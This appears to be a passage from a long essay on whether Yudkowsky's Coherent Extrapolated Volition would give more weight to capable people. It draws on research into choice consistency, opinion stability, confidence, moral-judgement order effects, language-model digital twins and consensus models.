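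Students in different countries can differ much less in consistency than in test scores. Cappelen, Kariv and colleagues (2023), in *The development gap in economic rationality of future elites*, gave students at elite universities in the United States and Africa risky choices with real payments. Most students in both groups made choices that fitted a consistent ranking, but the US students scored substantially higher on consistency. That gap was much smaller than the gap on a standard test of cognitive ability.

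An earlier working paper, *Is there a development gap in rationality?* (2014), described the result differently. It compared students at a leading American university with students at the University of Dar es Salaam in Tanzania, and reported very small or no significant differences in rationality. Both versions report a much larger gap on the cognitive test. The students were paid according to their choices but not for their test answers, so a difference in effort could explain part of that gap.

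These students were among the most able people in their societies, so the comparison provides little evidence about less educated people in either country. It does suggest that weighting preferences by consistency instead of test scores would reduce the American students' advantage but not remove it.

Inconsistency can also be temporary. In *Cognitive Fatigue Destabilizes Economic Decision Making Preferences and Strategies*, Mullette-Gillman, Leong and Kurnianingsih (2015) gave one group 60 to 90 minutes of demanding mental work while another watched relaxing videos. Everyone made economic choices before and after, and fatigue made people's preferences and strategies less stable. An assessor who questioned some people when they were rested and others after a long shift could mistake a difference in working conditions for a difference in character.

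### Noise that looks like a preference

Capable people may also want different things from less capable people. In the study by Burks and colleagues, people with higher scores were more patient, and they were more willing to take a gamble that paid well on average when the lottery could only bring gains. But inconsistency alone can look like a different preference.

Andersson, Holm and colleagues (2016) showed this for attitudes to risk in *Risk Aversion Relates to Cognitive Ability*, using a large sample of Danish adults. Participants saw lists of ten choices between a safer lottery and a riskier one. On the first line of the first list, the safer lottery gave an even chance of 30 or 50 Danish crowns, and the riskier one an even chance of 5 or 60. The riskier lottery's higher prize rose with each line, up to 220. The usual measure of caution is the number of times a person chooses the safer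 lottery.

Suppose someone would take the safer lottery *n* times out of ten if they made no mistakes, but on each line there is a probability *e* that they pick at random. On average they will take it *n* + (5 − *n*)*e* times, so mistakes move everyone's average towards five, the middle of the list. Someone mildly averse to risk would take the safer lottery three times on the first list. If *e* is 0.4, their average rises to 3.8 and they look more cautious than they are.

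Andersson and colleagues then used a second list on which the same mildly cautious person would take the safer lottery seven times. On this list, mistakes reduce the average to 6.2, so the person looks bolder. If less able people make more mistakes but have the same attitude to risk, they should seem too cautious on the first list and too bold on the second.

The correlation between test scores and safe choices did reverse between the two lists. It was −0.073 among the 1,756 people who completed the first list and +0.114 among the 1,142 who completed the second. The reversal also appeared among the 905 people in both analyses. The same ability could not have made people both more and less averse to risk.

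When Andersson and colleagues fitted a model that allowed the amount of noise in people's choices to vary with ability, ability was no longer significantly related to attitude to risk, but it was clearly related to lower noise. Answering ten more questions correctly on the 20-question test was associated with a reduction in noise of about two-fifths of the average level, and being 30 years younger was associated with a reduction of about the same size. People with at least four years of higher education also chose less noisily than people with only basic schooling, even after the model accounted for test scores.

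Andersson and colleagues' noise explanation accounts for much of the earlier result on risk, because two of the lists that Burks and colleagues used would make inconsistent people look too cautious. A third list, which involved possible losses, would make them look not cautious enough, and people with low scores did gamble more on it. Andersson and colleagues did not test whether noise also explains the difference in patience.

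An AI that ignored differences in how noisily people choose would therefore misread less able people's preferences as well as giving them less weight. It would judge these people to be cautious or bold because of the list of options it had shown them.

### Stability of opinions

Political scientists have argued for sixty years about whether ordinary people's policy opinions are stable. The dispute began with Philip Converse's *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), which used interviews with the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Many people's answers to the same question changed from one interview to the next in a pattern close to chance, and Converse concluded that a large part of the public had no real opinion on these matters. He also found that the opinions of candidates for Congress fitted together much more closely than those of the public.

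On this account, a rule that rewarded stability would mostly reward the politically engaged, and would be right to do so, because the others had no preference to count. The alternative account is that the questions cause the instability. *Decomposing Public Opinion* (Lauderdale, Hanretty and Vivyan, 2018) explains that large measurement errors can make a stable attitude produce volatile answers. *Using Multiple Measures to Gauge and Reduce Survey Error* (Ansolabehere) lists vague concepts, confusing wording and inattentive respondents among the common sources of error. The first two are faults in the survey, though confusing questions may be harder for people with little schooling.

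In *The Strength of Issues*, Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder (2008) tested this account by averaging each person's answers to many questions on one broad subject, such as government involvement in the economy or moral issues. Random errors in different answers partly cancel out, so the average should be steadier than any single answer. They found that the averages grew steadily more stable as more questions were included, and could be almost as stable as people's attachment to a party. The averages also predicted people's votes for president much better than single answers did.

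A standard formula shows how large the effect can be. It assumes that all the questions measure one stable attitude equally well, with independent errors. If *r* is the correlation between people's answers to a single question in one survey and their answers to it in a later one, the average of *k* answers has a correlation of *kr*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) with the same average in the later survey. When *r* is 0.4, this correlation is 0.77 with five questions, 0.87 with ten and 0.93 with twenty.

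If everyone's underlying opinions are equally stable, better measurement removes the differences in measured stability, so people who gave steadier answers to single questions lose their advantage.

But a rising correlation across a population doesn't prove that everyone has a stable opinion. Suppose 40% of people always give the same answer and the other 60% toss a coin every time. The correlation for a single question is again 0.4. With ten questions, the coin-tossers' averages move towards the midpoint while the others' stay at the ends of the scale, and the correlation again rises to 0.87. The two populations produce the same figures, but in the second one most people have no opinion to measure. Asking more questions would reveal this and leave the decision to the steady 40%.

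We therefore have to look at different kinds of people separately. Freeder, Lenz and Turney do this in *The Importance of Knowing "What Goes with What"* (2019), using surveys spanning decades. They divide people by whether they know which issue positions go together ideologically, for example that people who support higher public spending usually also support higher taxes. People who know this have much steadier opinions than people who don't. Freeder and colleagues estimate that only about 20% to 40% of the American public hold opinions that fit together in this way.

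If that is correct, stability favours capable people, but only in a narrow sense. Knowing what goes with what means knowing how parties and ideologies bundle their positions. Someone can learn this by following politics closely, and may then hold steady opinions because they repeat what their party's leaders say. Researchers have hardly ever tested whether stable opinions are more likely than unstable ones to rest on a person's own principles. A person who adopts a party's whole programme could score very highly on stability without having reflected on any of it. As with the ten people who learned from one textbook, a rule that rewarded such followers for their steadiness would count the leaders' opinion many times over.

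Reflection can make an opinion less steady. A person who has considered the arguments for and against abortion may have mixed feelings and answer differently depending on which argument they have in mind that day. Studies have had conflicting results on whether people with mixed feelings change their answers more often.

There is also substantial evidence against a large gap. In American surveys that questioned the same people repeatedly in the 1970s, 1990s and 2010s, preferences were surprisingly stable at every level of political sophistication once researchers used a statistical model to separate out measurement error. That result depends on the model's assumptions about which part of an answer is error. Freeder and colleagues' result depends less on such assumptions, but it concerns issues on which parties have clear positions, where informed people have an obvious way to keep their answers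 consistent.

Both findings could be partly right. Less informed people may have stable leanings on broad subjects, which averaging reveals, but no settled view on many specific policies. A rule could then give full weight to their views on whether government should do more for the poor and less to their views on a particular tax credit. A single stability score for each person would not allow this.

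### Reported strength

Surveys often measure the strength of a preference by asking people to mark a scale, such as one from "strongly oppose" to "strongly support". Some people habitually choose the ends whatever the subject, which survey researchers call *extreme response style*. Greenleaf's *Measuring Extreme Response Style* (1992) links this habit to lower education and income. If the link holds generally, a rule that used reported strength without correcting for this habit would favour less educated people, contrary to the worry about unchosen deference.

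Extreme answers on a rating scale are poor evidence that less educated people care more. Of two people who care equally about an issue, one may reserve the ends of the scale for matters of life and death while the other uses them to mean a plain yes or no. Education may also teach people to qualify their statements without changing what they want.

Normalisation can reverse the advantage. Suppose Rosa and Karim each answer ten questions on a scale from −3 to +3. Rosa picks 3 or −3 every time. Karim picks 3 or −3 on the first question and 1 or −1 on the other nine. If the rule takes their answers at face value, they have equal weight on the first question, and Rosa has three times Karim's weight on each of the others. If the rule instead divides each person's answers by their typical size, measured as the square root of the average squared answer, it divides Rosa's by 3 and Karim's by about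 1.34. Rosa's weight becomes 1 on every question, while Karim's becomes about 2.2 on the first and 0.75 on the rest.

After this adjustment, Karim gains on the matter he cares about most because he used the scale to show his priorities. If educated people do that more often, the adjustment would turn their disadvantage into an advantage on their top priorities. The adjustment corrects for a person's general tendency to give extreme answers, but it assumes that people who mark every question alike care equally about all of them. Rosa might have a clear priority that doesn't show in her answers.

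Asking people to make trade-offs would avoid some of this, since Rosa would have to say which of two things she would give up. But it would bring back an earlier problem, that people with lower test scores choose less consistently. The evidence therefore shows only that different ways of measuring strength would favour different people, not that capable people have stronger or weaker preferences.

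### Confidence

A rule that gives more weight to confident preferences would favour capable people if they were surer of their views than other people are. But confidence can be a poor guide to accuracy, as Rollwage, Dolan and Fleming found in *Metacognitive Failure as a Feature of Those Holding Radical Beliefs* (2018).

Two samples from the general population, of 381 and 417 people, completed questionnaires that measured how radical their political beliefs were. The participants then judged which of two patches contained more dots, and rated their confidence in each answer. The task has nothing to do with politics, so prior knowledge and loyalty to a cause could not affect the answers. People with more radical beliefs had less insight into whether they had answered correctly. They also adjusted their confidence less when they saw further evidence after making a choice.

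The participants with radical beliefs were no worse at judging dots, but their confidence was a poorer guide to when they had judged correctly. Differences in task performance did not explain this, and an assessor who looked only at accuracy would miss it.

The experiment concerns confidence in answers about dots, and it does not show whether educated people are more confident. Someone may have little insight into those answers but know very well what they want from life. The experiment is relevant to a weighting rule because confidence can reflect resistance to correction, and even educated people and skilled reasoners may resist correction.

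Burks and colleagues provide some evidence on a related skill, predicting what other people will do. Their trainee drivers played a game in which the first player decided whether to send $5 to the second. The experimenters doubled any money sent, and the second player decided how much to send back. Sixty-seven per cent of first players sent the money, but the trainees' average estimate was 50.2%. Trainees with higher test scores made more accurate estimates, both of this and of how much second players would return after receiving the $5.

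Ability improved these predictions with one exception. When asked how much second players would send back after receiving *nothing*, the quarter with the highest test scores did worse, and significantly underestimated other people's generosity. The trainees were not asked how sure they were of each estimate, so the study cannot show whether a rule based on confidence would have identified the most accurate among them.

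### Reflection

Professional philosophers should benefit most clearly from a rule that rewards "settled philosophy", because they have years of practice at finding contradictions in moral views, including their own. If their judgements were steadier than other people's, that would strongly support the worry that the 2004 rule favours reflective people.

In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested whether philosophers' moral judgements are steadier than other people's. They gave hypothetical cases in varying orders to professional philosophers, academics in other fields and non-academics. The cases concerned the difference between harming someone as a means and as a side effect, the difference between acting and failing to act, or the role of luck in blame. The order of the cases shifted the judgements of all three groups by similar amounts, though it should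 not affect a settled view.

The order in which the philosophers saw the cases also substantially affected which related general principles they endorsed afterwards. This is a serious problem for any test of individual coherence. A philosopher who judges two cases alike because of their order, and then rejects the principle that would distinguish them, has coherent views. Had the order been reversed, the same philosopher might have held different but equally coherent views. The muddle discount would not penalise either set of views, but a test of stability under different orderings would detect the problem.

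In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested whether more reflection would reduce the effects of order and wording. They made some participants wait before answering and encouraged them to consider other versions of the case and other ways of describing it, but the effects were no smaller. Philosophers were no less affected than other academics, and those who claimed expertise on the issue were no less affected than the rest. Nor were participants who said they already had a stable opinion, so an assessor could not have identified the people with steady judgments by asking them.

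These experiments used a few familiar puzzles, chosen because people find them difficult. They do not show that philosophers' views on ordinary moral questions, or on how they want to live, are as easy to shift. A short delay is also very different from the long development Yudkowsky imagines. But for now the experiments do not support the idea that people trained in moral reflection would score higher on a test of stability.

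### The measures compared

"Capability" means something slightly different in each line of research: test scores, years of schooling, knowledge of politics or a profession. None of the experiments on choice tested how well people express themselves, and the pattern tests were designed to depend little on verbal skill. An AI that learned preferences from conversation might favour articulate people in ways these results would not predict.

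| Measure | Do capable people score higher? | Size | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency of choice, within a country | Yes | 2.6 points between education groups in Choi and colleagues; about 25% (risk) and 15% (waiting) between top and bottom test quarters in Burks and colleagues | Good: large samples and real payments, with the same direction in Dutch, American and Danish studies; limited to choices about money |
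| Consistency of choice, between countries | American elite students score higher than African ones | Smaller than the gap in test scores; the two versions of the research describe it differently | Moderate: elite students only |
| Stability of policy opinions | Yes for people who know which positions go together; disputed after correction for measurement error | No agreed figure | Moderate: decades of surveys, but the result depends on how researchers separate error from change |
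| Reported strength | Possibly lower | No reliable figure | Weak: habits in using a scale are hard to separate from caring |
| Confidence | Unknown | No direct estimate; people with radical beliefs have less insight into their own errors | Indirect: two samples, but on a task about dots |
| Stability of moral judgements when order changes | No, for philosophers | Effects similar to those in comparison groups | Moderate: controlled experiments on a few puzzle cases |

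## Whether extrapolation removes the differences between people

The gaps in that table are between people as they are now. If extrapolation brings everyone to the same level, those gaps will close before CEV combines anyone's preferences.

### The levelling argument

Extrapolation supplies most of what "capability" means here. The imagined Fred knows the facts relevant to a question and thinks faster, a phrase Yudkowsky stretches to include thinking smarter. He also has time to reflect, since the changes the AI imagines include thinking for a year and growing up for another fifty years. Skill with words stops mattering because the AI works from a detailed model of each mind, not from what people manage to say.

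Contradictions should largely disappear too. If someone's preferences are circular, the AI can point this out to the imagined person and let them decide what to change. It does this for each person separately before combining preferences, so little muddle would remain for a muddle discount to penalise. Factual disagreements should also shrink, because perfect reasoners who start from the same assumptions and share all their evidence reach the same conclusions.

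Yudkowsky reasons similarly in reply to Samantha Atkins, who suggests that the vision of a rare individual or group might be a better goal than the collective one, and that most people might even come to share it once they were wise enough. He replies that the purpose of extrapolation is to find out what people would want if they were wise enough. If even the best people fall short, the AI will have to extrapolate them too, so he asks, "why not extrapolate everyone?"

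On this view, extrapolation gives everyone whatever made capable people's judgement better, so there is no reason to single those people out. People may still disagree about ends or differ in how much they care, but these are not differences in capability.

The argument is strong if a person's weight depends only on the preferences they have after extrapolation. Under the 2004 rule, the weight may also depend on how far those preferences are from their current ones.

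### The discount for distance

Suppose a fully informed view of some question is 2 steps of explanation away from a programmer's present view and 10 steps away from Fred's. If the AI takes both of them all the way, they end up equally well informed, but Fred ends up further from his present self. If it takes both of them only 2 steps, Fred is still 8 steps short. Making them equally well informed therefore requires the first option, under which Fred's preferences are discounted more if the rule applies the discount to each person separately.

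Distance is meant to weaken a "yes" faster than a "no". For example, each step could reduce the weight of a "yes" by 20% and the weight of a "no" by 5%.

| | Weight of a "yes" | Weight of a "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Programmer, 2 steps | 0.64 | 0.90 |
| Fred, 10 steps | 0.11 | 0.60 |
| Programmer's advantage | 6 to 1 | 1.5 to 1 |

Suppose there are 20 people like the programmer and 80 like Fred. Each group wants a different project, only one can go ahead, and neither group minds the other's. The programmers' project wins by 12.8 to 8.6. If the groups swap projects, the programmers' choice still wins, although four in five people want the other project.

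If each group strongly objects to the other's project, neither project goes ahead. The 80 block the programmers' project by 47.9 to 12.8, and the programmers block the 80's project by 18.1 to 8.6. Fred's group therefore keeps real protection against what the AI might do to them. But a veto only helps people who prefer things as they are. Anyone who needs the AI to change something depends on the weight given to their "yes", and Fred's group has lost most of that weight.

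Fred's disadvantage depends on the subject. He has never heard of paperclips, but he already doesn't want an AI to fill the solar system with them, and if he were ill, he would readily agree that he wants a cure. The programmer might need a longer explanation than Fred does of how Fred's people should share food. Fred's disadvantage is greatest on questions about technology, institutions and the design of minds, and a very powerful AI would face many of these.

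A longer education also gives a person more chances to turn out differently, as with the code Fred might write for a safe AI. Suppose each step carries a 5% chance that some accident, such as which teacher he meets, reverses his view on a yes-or-no question. After 2 steps, the programmer has a 90.5% chance of holding her more likely view. After 10 steps, Fred has only a 67.4% chance of holding his. If the AI weights each possible outcome by its probability, the programmer adds a net 0.81 to her likelier side, and Fred adds 0.35 to his. Fred then has less than half the programmer's weight, even though the AI applies no explicit discount for spread.

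The AI would also defer to some people's actual choices more than others'. Yudkowsky expects CEV to turn gradually into direct voting, as people become wise enough for their decisions to match their volitions. Until then, a person's decision counts for something, but the AI may override it if their future self would predictably be horrified. Someone whose decisions already match their extrapolated preferences can therefore in effect vote directly from the start, while everyone else has a representative, constructed by the AI, who may vote against what they decided.

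### Infants and people with dementia

Extrapolation has very little to start from for some people. Yudkowsky discusses infants and people with brain damage or Alzheimer's disease when he considers a different scheme, in which the AI acts on each individual's volition separately. Extrapolated on their own, they might lack the moral and social complexity to want what other people would call rescue. Genes and parents set an infant on course to become an adult, but nothing in its mind at six months represents that goal. An AI that gave the infant more knowledge and brainpower, and took its present wishes literally, might produce only a superhuman infant.

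He suggests that humanity might instead define a range of acceptable starting states and require every other mind to grow into one of them. A 6-year-old, for example, would have to become an 18-year-old before choosing where to go next. He leaves the decision to the extrapolated majority.

If the AI imagines infants as adults, they become as capable as everyone else but still have little influence. Changing what a six-month-old wants would hardly change the adult the AI imagines, because that adult's values depend mostly on genes and on the upbringing the AI imagines. The influence belongs largely to whoever chooses that upbringing. If they choose one like their own, the infants become extra votes for their values.

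When a person has dementia, the AI has to choose whether to start from their past or present self. For example, a woman who was a vegetarian for forty years might now, with advanced Alzheimer's disease, happily ask for bacon. If the AI restores her memories and reasoning before asking what she wants, she may refuse it. This refusal is at no distance from the woman she was at sixty, but it may be at long distance from the woman she is today, because she can no longer follow the reasons for it. The choice of starting point therefore affects both what she wants and how much her preference counts.

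### If everyone starts far away

Defenders of levelling can reply that every human is so far from the fully informed view that the differences between people hardly matter. Like Fred, the programmer doesn't know how to write the code for a safe AI. Perhaps she is 1,000 steps away from the fully informed view and Fred is 1,008.

Whether those 8 steps matter depends on how the rule discounts distance. If a person's weight is inversely proportional to distance, the programmer gets only 0.8% more than Fred. If the rule treats everything beyond a person's comprehension alike, they get equal weight. But if each step reduces weight by 20%, she still gets six times Fred's weight, because the first 1,000 steps reduce both weights by the same proportion, although both would then be too small to affect the outcome.

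The reply is also weaker at the medium distances from which CEV would take most of its positive guidance. Yudkowsky imagines extrapolating far enough for people's "medium-distance wishes" to agree, and consulting more distant selves mainly for their vetoes. Extrapolating to a medium distance might take only 10 or 20 steps in total, so a gap of 8 is large.

Extrapolating further would make the gaps between people proportionally smaller, but it might also remove what makes the result the person's own. According to Sobel (1994), many philosophers think that what is good for people is what they would want if they were fully informed. He argues in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that this approach is unworkable. Murphy (1999) quotes his point that the limitations removed by full information "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value". If extrapolation went so far that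 everyone wanted the same thing whatever they had wanted before, people would have equal influence only in the sense that nobody's original preferences affected the result.

### Different routes to the ideal

Sobel argues that an informed self could compare the lives open to a person only if it knew what each life is like from the inside. If it lived them one after another and remembered them all, it could not experience a life as someone who has known no other life does. If it forgot each life before starting the next, it would have no single standpoint from which to compare them, and its verdicts might contradict each other.

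This difficulty may affect some people more than others. The programmer has probably heard of many ways to live and chosen among some of them, so more information might leave much of what she values unchanged. Fred has known only one way of life, and part of its value to him may depend on his not knowing others. If so, full knowledge would change him more than it would change her.

Extrapolation can also lead to different values depending on the route it takes. Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, considers choices between a religious and a secular life, between business and the arts, and between developing the intellect and developing empathy. Each choice would make us a different person, with different loves and hates, so it is hard to see how we could compare the options fairly in advance.

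CEV leans towards developing people's intellect, because it extrapolates what they would want if they knew more and thought faster. It also makes them more the people they wish to be, so those who wish they were kinder would have their empathy developed too, but everyone gets the intellectual training whether or not they value it. If that training tends to make people value what intellectuals value, the extrapolated population will want more of what capable people already want. Capable people would then gain even if everyone's extrapolated preferences counted equally.

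Some people may also be more affected by the route than others. As an illustration, suppose a bag holds three red counters and one blue one, and someone repeatedly draws a counter at random and puts it back with another of the same colour. The share of red eventually settles at a level that depends largely on the early draws. That level is 75% on average, but it is below half in one case out of eight. If the bag starts with 30 red counters and 10 blue ones, the average is still 75%, but red ends up below half in only about one case in 1,900.

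If each counter stands for an existing commitment, someone with many commitments is much easier to extrapolate than someone with few, even if both start out leaning the same way. The first person's extrapolated preferences have less spread, so that person keeps more weight. Education and reflection may give a person more commitments, but so may age, religious practice or a lifetime in one trade. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiments on the order of moral cases count against assuming that reflective people are less sensitive to the route.

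The AI might let people choose their own route. Yudkowsky wants the AI to extrapolate each person "as we wish that extrapolated", so a person's wishes about how to change help determine how the AI imagines them changing. This favours people who have such wishes. A philosopher may have firm views on how to weigh intuitions against principles, when to trust an emotion and which experiences would distort her judgement. Most people have never considered these questions, so their wishes leave more routes open, which allows more spread.

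However, the people who gain most from this might be dogmatic. Suppose a man wants the AI to imagine him learning nothing that would shake his faith. If the AI respects this, his extrapolated preferences have little spread and little distance from his present ones, so they keep almost all their weight. CEV has a partial safeguard. In one version of the diamond story, Fred refuses to consider that the diamond might be in box B, or to discuss what should happen if he is wrong, but would still be indignant to find box A empty. Yudkowsky calls this muddle. The safeguard works because Fred's mistake would eventually disappoint him, so it would not apply to a man who never finds out that he is wrong, or who wouldn't mind if he did.

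### How well an AI can predict different people

Even if everyone's preferences were extrapolated the same distance in the same way, the AI would still have to predict the result for each person. How well it does this can affect a person's weight, because Yudkowsky's spread includes unpredictability that comes from the AI's lack of knowledge or computing power. If the AI understands one person less well than another, the first person's preferences have more spread and their "yes" counts for less.

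Researchers can test predictions of people's present preferences, but not of their extrapolated ones. They give a language model detailed information about a real person and ask it to answer new questions as that person would. A model used this way is known as a *digital twin*.

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the largest tests. Each digital twin used one person's earlier answers to more than 500 questions about personality, reasoning, economic choices and background. Across 19 new studies, 1,784 people and their twins answered the same questions, giving 164 outcomes to compare. The twins were more accurate for people with more education and higher incomes, and for people with moderate political views and moderate religious attendance.

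This is the most direct evidence that an AI might predict capable people better, but the comparison between groups was exploratory, and education and income are only stand-ins for capability. The twins were also poor predictors overall. Their accuracy was one minus their average error as a fraction of the answer scale's range, so a twin that answered 6 on a 1-to-7 scale when the person had answered 5 scored 0.833.

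| Source of the answer | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.629 |
| Model with no information about the person | 0.734 |
| Model with 14 demographic facts | 0.746 |
| Full digital twin | 0.748 |

Hundreds of personal answers therefore added almost nothing to accuracy once the model had the demographic facts. They helped it tell people apart, raising the average correlation between predicted and real answers from 0.145 to 0.197, but that is still weak. An earlier test in *Twin-2K-500* (2025), which introduced the dataset behind these twins, had looked much better, with accuracy at 87% of a benchmark based on how well people reproduce their own answers.

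The education gap may have more than one cause. Peng and colleagues note that the text used to train language models over-represents some groups. They also found that the twins' answers were closer to the model's default answers than to the real people's answers. A twin of an educated moderate could therefore be accurate because that person happens to answer much like the default, rather than because the model captures how they think.

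Another possible cause is that some people answer less consistently. Suppose one person repeats 90% of their own answers two weeks later and another repeats 75%. If their twins match 72% and 60% of their answers respectively, the twins have done equally well relative to each person's consistency, because both reach four-fifths of it. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes earlier research on twins that corrected for consistency in this way. Peng and colleagues compared groups on uncorrected accuracy, so differences in consistency could explain part of the gap they found. A person who is hard to predict for this reason would still have more spread.

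The twins also tended to answer perfectly on questions with right answers, even when the people they represented did not. CEV is meant to work out what a particular person would want if they had better information. A model that gives its own well-informed answer has replaced the person instead of extrapolating them, and this would happen most often to the people who know least.

#### From prediction errors to influence

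A small example with invented percentages shows how reliance on a default changes influence. Two equally large groups, educated people and everyone else, rate a policy from 0 to 100, and the model's default answer is 50. An educated person's twin moves 30% of the way from the default to that person's true rating, while anyone else's twin moves 15% of the way.

| True ratings | Twins' ratings | Average of the twins |
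|---|---|---|
| Educated 80, others 20 | 59 and 45.5 | 52.25 |
| Educated 20, others 80 | 41 and 54.5 | 47.75 |

The true average is 50 in both rows. The twins' average leans towards the educated group's view in both, so that group would always win if the AI adopted any policy with an average above 50. The AI counts every twin equally and has no bias about the policy itself. Each educated person has twice the influence of anyone outside the group, but even they control only 30% of their own twin's rating, and the default determines the rest.

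#### Whether better data or models would help

Richer information about people can narrow the gaps between groups, but it can also widen them. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024) compares simulations built from interviews with simulations built from demographic facts. On a personality test, the demographic simulations' scores ranged from 0.20 for the youngest adults to 0.60 for people aged 65 to 74. The interview simulations' scores ranged from 0.54 to 0.78 across age groups, so the gap shrank from 0.40 to 0.24. The gap between political ideologies fell from 0.16 to 0.06. However, simulations built from survey answers had a larger gap between supporters of different parties than the demographic ones, at 0.30 compared with 0.22.

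Newer models have not reliably done better. Peng and colleagues tried several, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and got their best results from the older GPT-4.1. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) compares 640 simulated people with real survey respondents who chose between the same pairs of options. The six models it tests differed from the real population by 23 to 31 percentage points on average, and GPT-6-sol, at 31, was no closer than GPT-4.1-mini, at 30. An AI powerful enough to carry out CEV would presumably understand people much better than these models, but its task would also be much harder.

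Evidence on other groups suggests that education may not be the largest source of difference. *SimBench* (2025) measures how much worse models perform when simulating a specific group instead of the general population. Performance fell most for groups defined by how religious people are, by 9.9 points, compared with 5.0 for political affiliation. These figures are probably upper limits, because the test used questions on which groups differ most. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026), simulated respondents agreed with one another more than real people do. They anticipated group differences on all four dimensions tested except ideology. *Necessary for What?* (2026) reports that models flatten differences between groups and suggests that the problem may be worse for small groups and for people who belong to several at once.

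CEV could partly avoid these problems by predicting populations instead of individuals. Yudkowsky suggests that an AI might predict what a planet's population would want much more reliably than what any one person would want. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) finds something similar on a smaller scale. On an American health and nutrition survey, language models could produce unbiased population estimates after calibration, although individual answers remained very hard to predict.

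An accurate estimate for the whole population doesn't guarantee equal influence. If the AI overestimates support for a policy by 10 points in one half of the population and underestimates it by 10 points in the other, the errors cancel out in the overall estimate. A rule that weights preferences by their strength or by agreement within groups could then weight the two halves wrongly. *Mind the Gaps* (2026) also notes that matching the overall distribution of answers more closely can make predictions of individual answers less accurate.

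Calibration is also limited because researchers correct a model by comparing its answers with those of real people, and no one can interview the person Fred would be after fifty more years of learning. An AI could check its short-range predictions, for example by explaining something to Fred and seeing whether he changes his mind. Fewer such checks are possible for longer extrapolations, so errors are hardest to detect for the people whose preferences must be extrapolated furthest.

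Yudkowsky also describes a possible bias that better data would not remove. A sufficiently detailed simulation of a person might be conscious, and an AI that had to avoid creating one might have to use cruder models. He worries that this might cause systematic errors but does not say whom the errors would affect.

### Growing up together

In CEV, people develop together. Yudkowsky thinks an AI that imagined each of us making our decisions in a padded cell would get us wrong, because we predictably influence one another. He hopes that including this influence will also capture the social forces that make people kinder, but some people have more influence than others.

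The statistician Morris DeGroot proposed a simple model of how a group reaches agreement. In each round, everyone replaces their opinion with a weighted average of their own and other people's opinions. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 100, Nadia starts at 100 and Omar at 0. Nadia gives her own opinion 90% of the weight and Omar's 10%, while Omar weights both equally.

| Round | Nadia | Omar | Equal average of the two |
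|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| 1 | 90 | 50 | 70 |
| 2 | 86 | 70 | 78 |
| 3 | 84.4 | 78 | 81.2 |
| In the long run | 83.3 | 83.3 | 83.3 |

They settle on 83.3, so Nadia has 5/6 of the influence and Omar has 1/6. Five times Nadia's opinion plus Omar's stays the same in every round. This total is 500 at the start, and after one round it is 5 × 90 + 50, which is also 500. When they agree, six times their shared opinion must equal 500, which gives 83.3. If they swap starting opinions, they settle on 16.7, which is again close to Nadia's starting view.

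Counting people equally afterwards can't undo this, because by then both people hold the same view. No muddle, spread or disagreement remains, so their preferences would be perfectly coherent under CEV. The last column also shows that the inequality grows with each round. In this model, the longer people grow up together, the further the result moves from an equal average of what they first wanted.

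In a larger group where everyone divides the weight they give to other people equally among them, each person's influence is inversely proportional to that weight. If 20 people are like Nadia and 80 are like Omar, the 20 have 200 shares of influence and the 80 have 160, so a fifth of the group has 56% of it. If someone gives no weight to other people, everyone eventually adopts their view.

In the model, stubborn people have more influence, whether or not they are capable. Reflective people therefore lose influence if reflection makes them readier to reconsider. People who take others' wishes seriously also lose influence to those who don't, which counts against the hope that growing up together will spread kindness.

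Capable people can also gain influence by attracting attention. Suppose three people each keep half the weight on their own view. Priya is an excellent speaker, so the other two each put 40% on her view and 10% on each other's, while she puts 25% on each of theirs. Priya ends up with 44% of the influence and the other two with 28% each, although she is no more stubborn than they are. If listeners give more credit to fluent speakers, being articulate still gives people more influence, even though the AI can read everyone's mind.

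On factual questions, unequal influence is sometimes justified. If Nadia's and Omar's errors are independent and neither errs in a particular direction, the 5-to-1 split is the most accurate one when Nadia's average squared error is a fifth of Omar's. If they are equally reliable, discussion still makes both of them more accurate, but it only reduces their average squared error to 72% of what either would have alone, while simply averaging their opinions would reduce it to 50%.

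Stubborn people are not reliably more accurate, though. In dot-judging experiments by Rollwage, Dolan and Fleming, which involved no discussion, people with radical beliefs responded less to new evidence but were no better at the task.

Defenders of the levelling argument can object that this model describes people as they are. The extrapolated Nadia and Omar would reason well, so on a question of fact they would exchange evidence instead of splitting the difference, and neither would hold out without good reason. That is a good reply when evidence can settle the question. If Nadia and Omar disagree about ends, evidence may not settle the matter, and who gives way may depend on temperament. Some people are proud of never changing their minds, and extrapolation would make Nadia less stubborn only if she wished to be, or would come to wish it.

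The AI would also have to estimate how readily each person yields to others' views, and small errors can have large effects. If Nadia really keeps 90% of the weight on her own view but the AI estimates 95%, her imagined advantage over Omar doubles to 10 to 1. Today's digital twins would be unreliable for this. Peng and colleagues found that the twins did worse on political questions and on questions where people might want to make a good impression. The twins were also more inclined than real people to believe that others are fair and can be trusted, so a simulated discussion among them might reach agreement more easily than a real one.

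Yudkowsky allows that CEV might exclude some social processes as not worth extrapolating, so the AI could leave out the influence people get from being stubborn or eloquent. It would then have to decide in each imagined conversation why someone changed their mind, for example whether Nadia persuaded Omar or wore him down.

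## Whether the extra influence is deference, and whether it is justified

If extrapolation leaves some of the difference between people in place, those with settled and consistent preferences will still carry more weight. Yudkowsky came close to this problem in 2004, when he considered whether extrapolated humanity might decide to weight people by wisdom and kindness. He disliked the idea because it "smacks of disenfranchisement". Yet in the same text he gives more weight to wishes that are free of muddle and rest on a "more settled philosophy".

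### Weighting by wisdom and weighting by clarity

His objection is partly about who defines wisdom. If the programmers write their own definition into the AI, they are "taking over the world by proxy", and he asks whether anyone would want al-Qaeda programmers to do the same. He also doesn't want the AI to look for people who consider themselves wise. He would leave the definition to a majority vote of extrapolated volitions.

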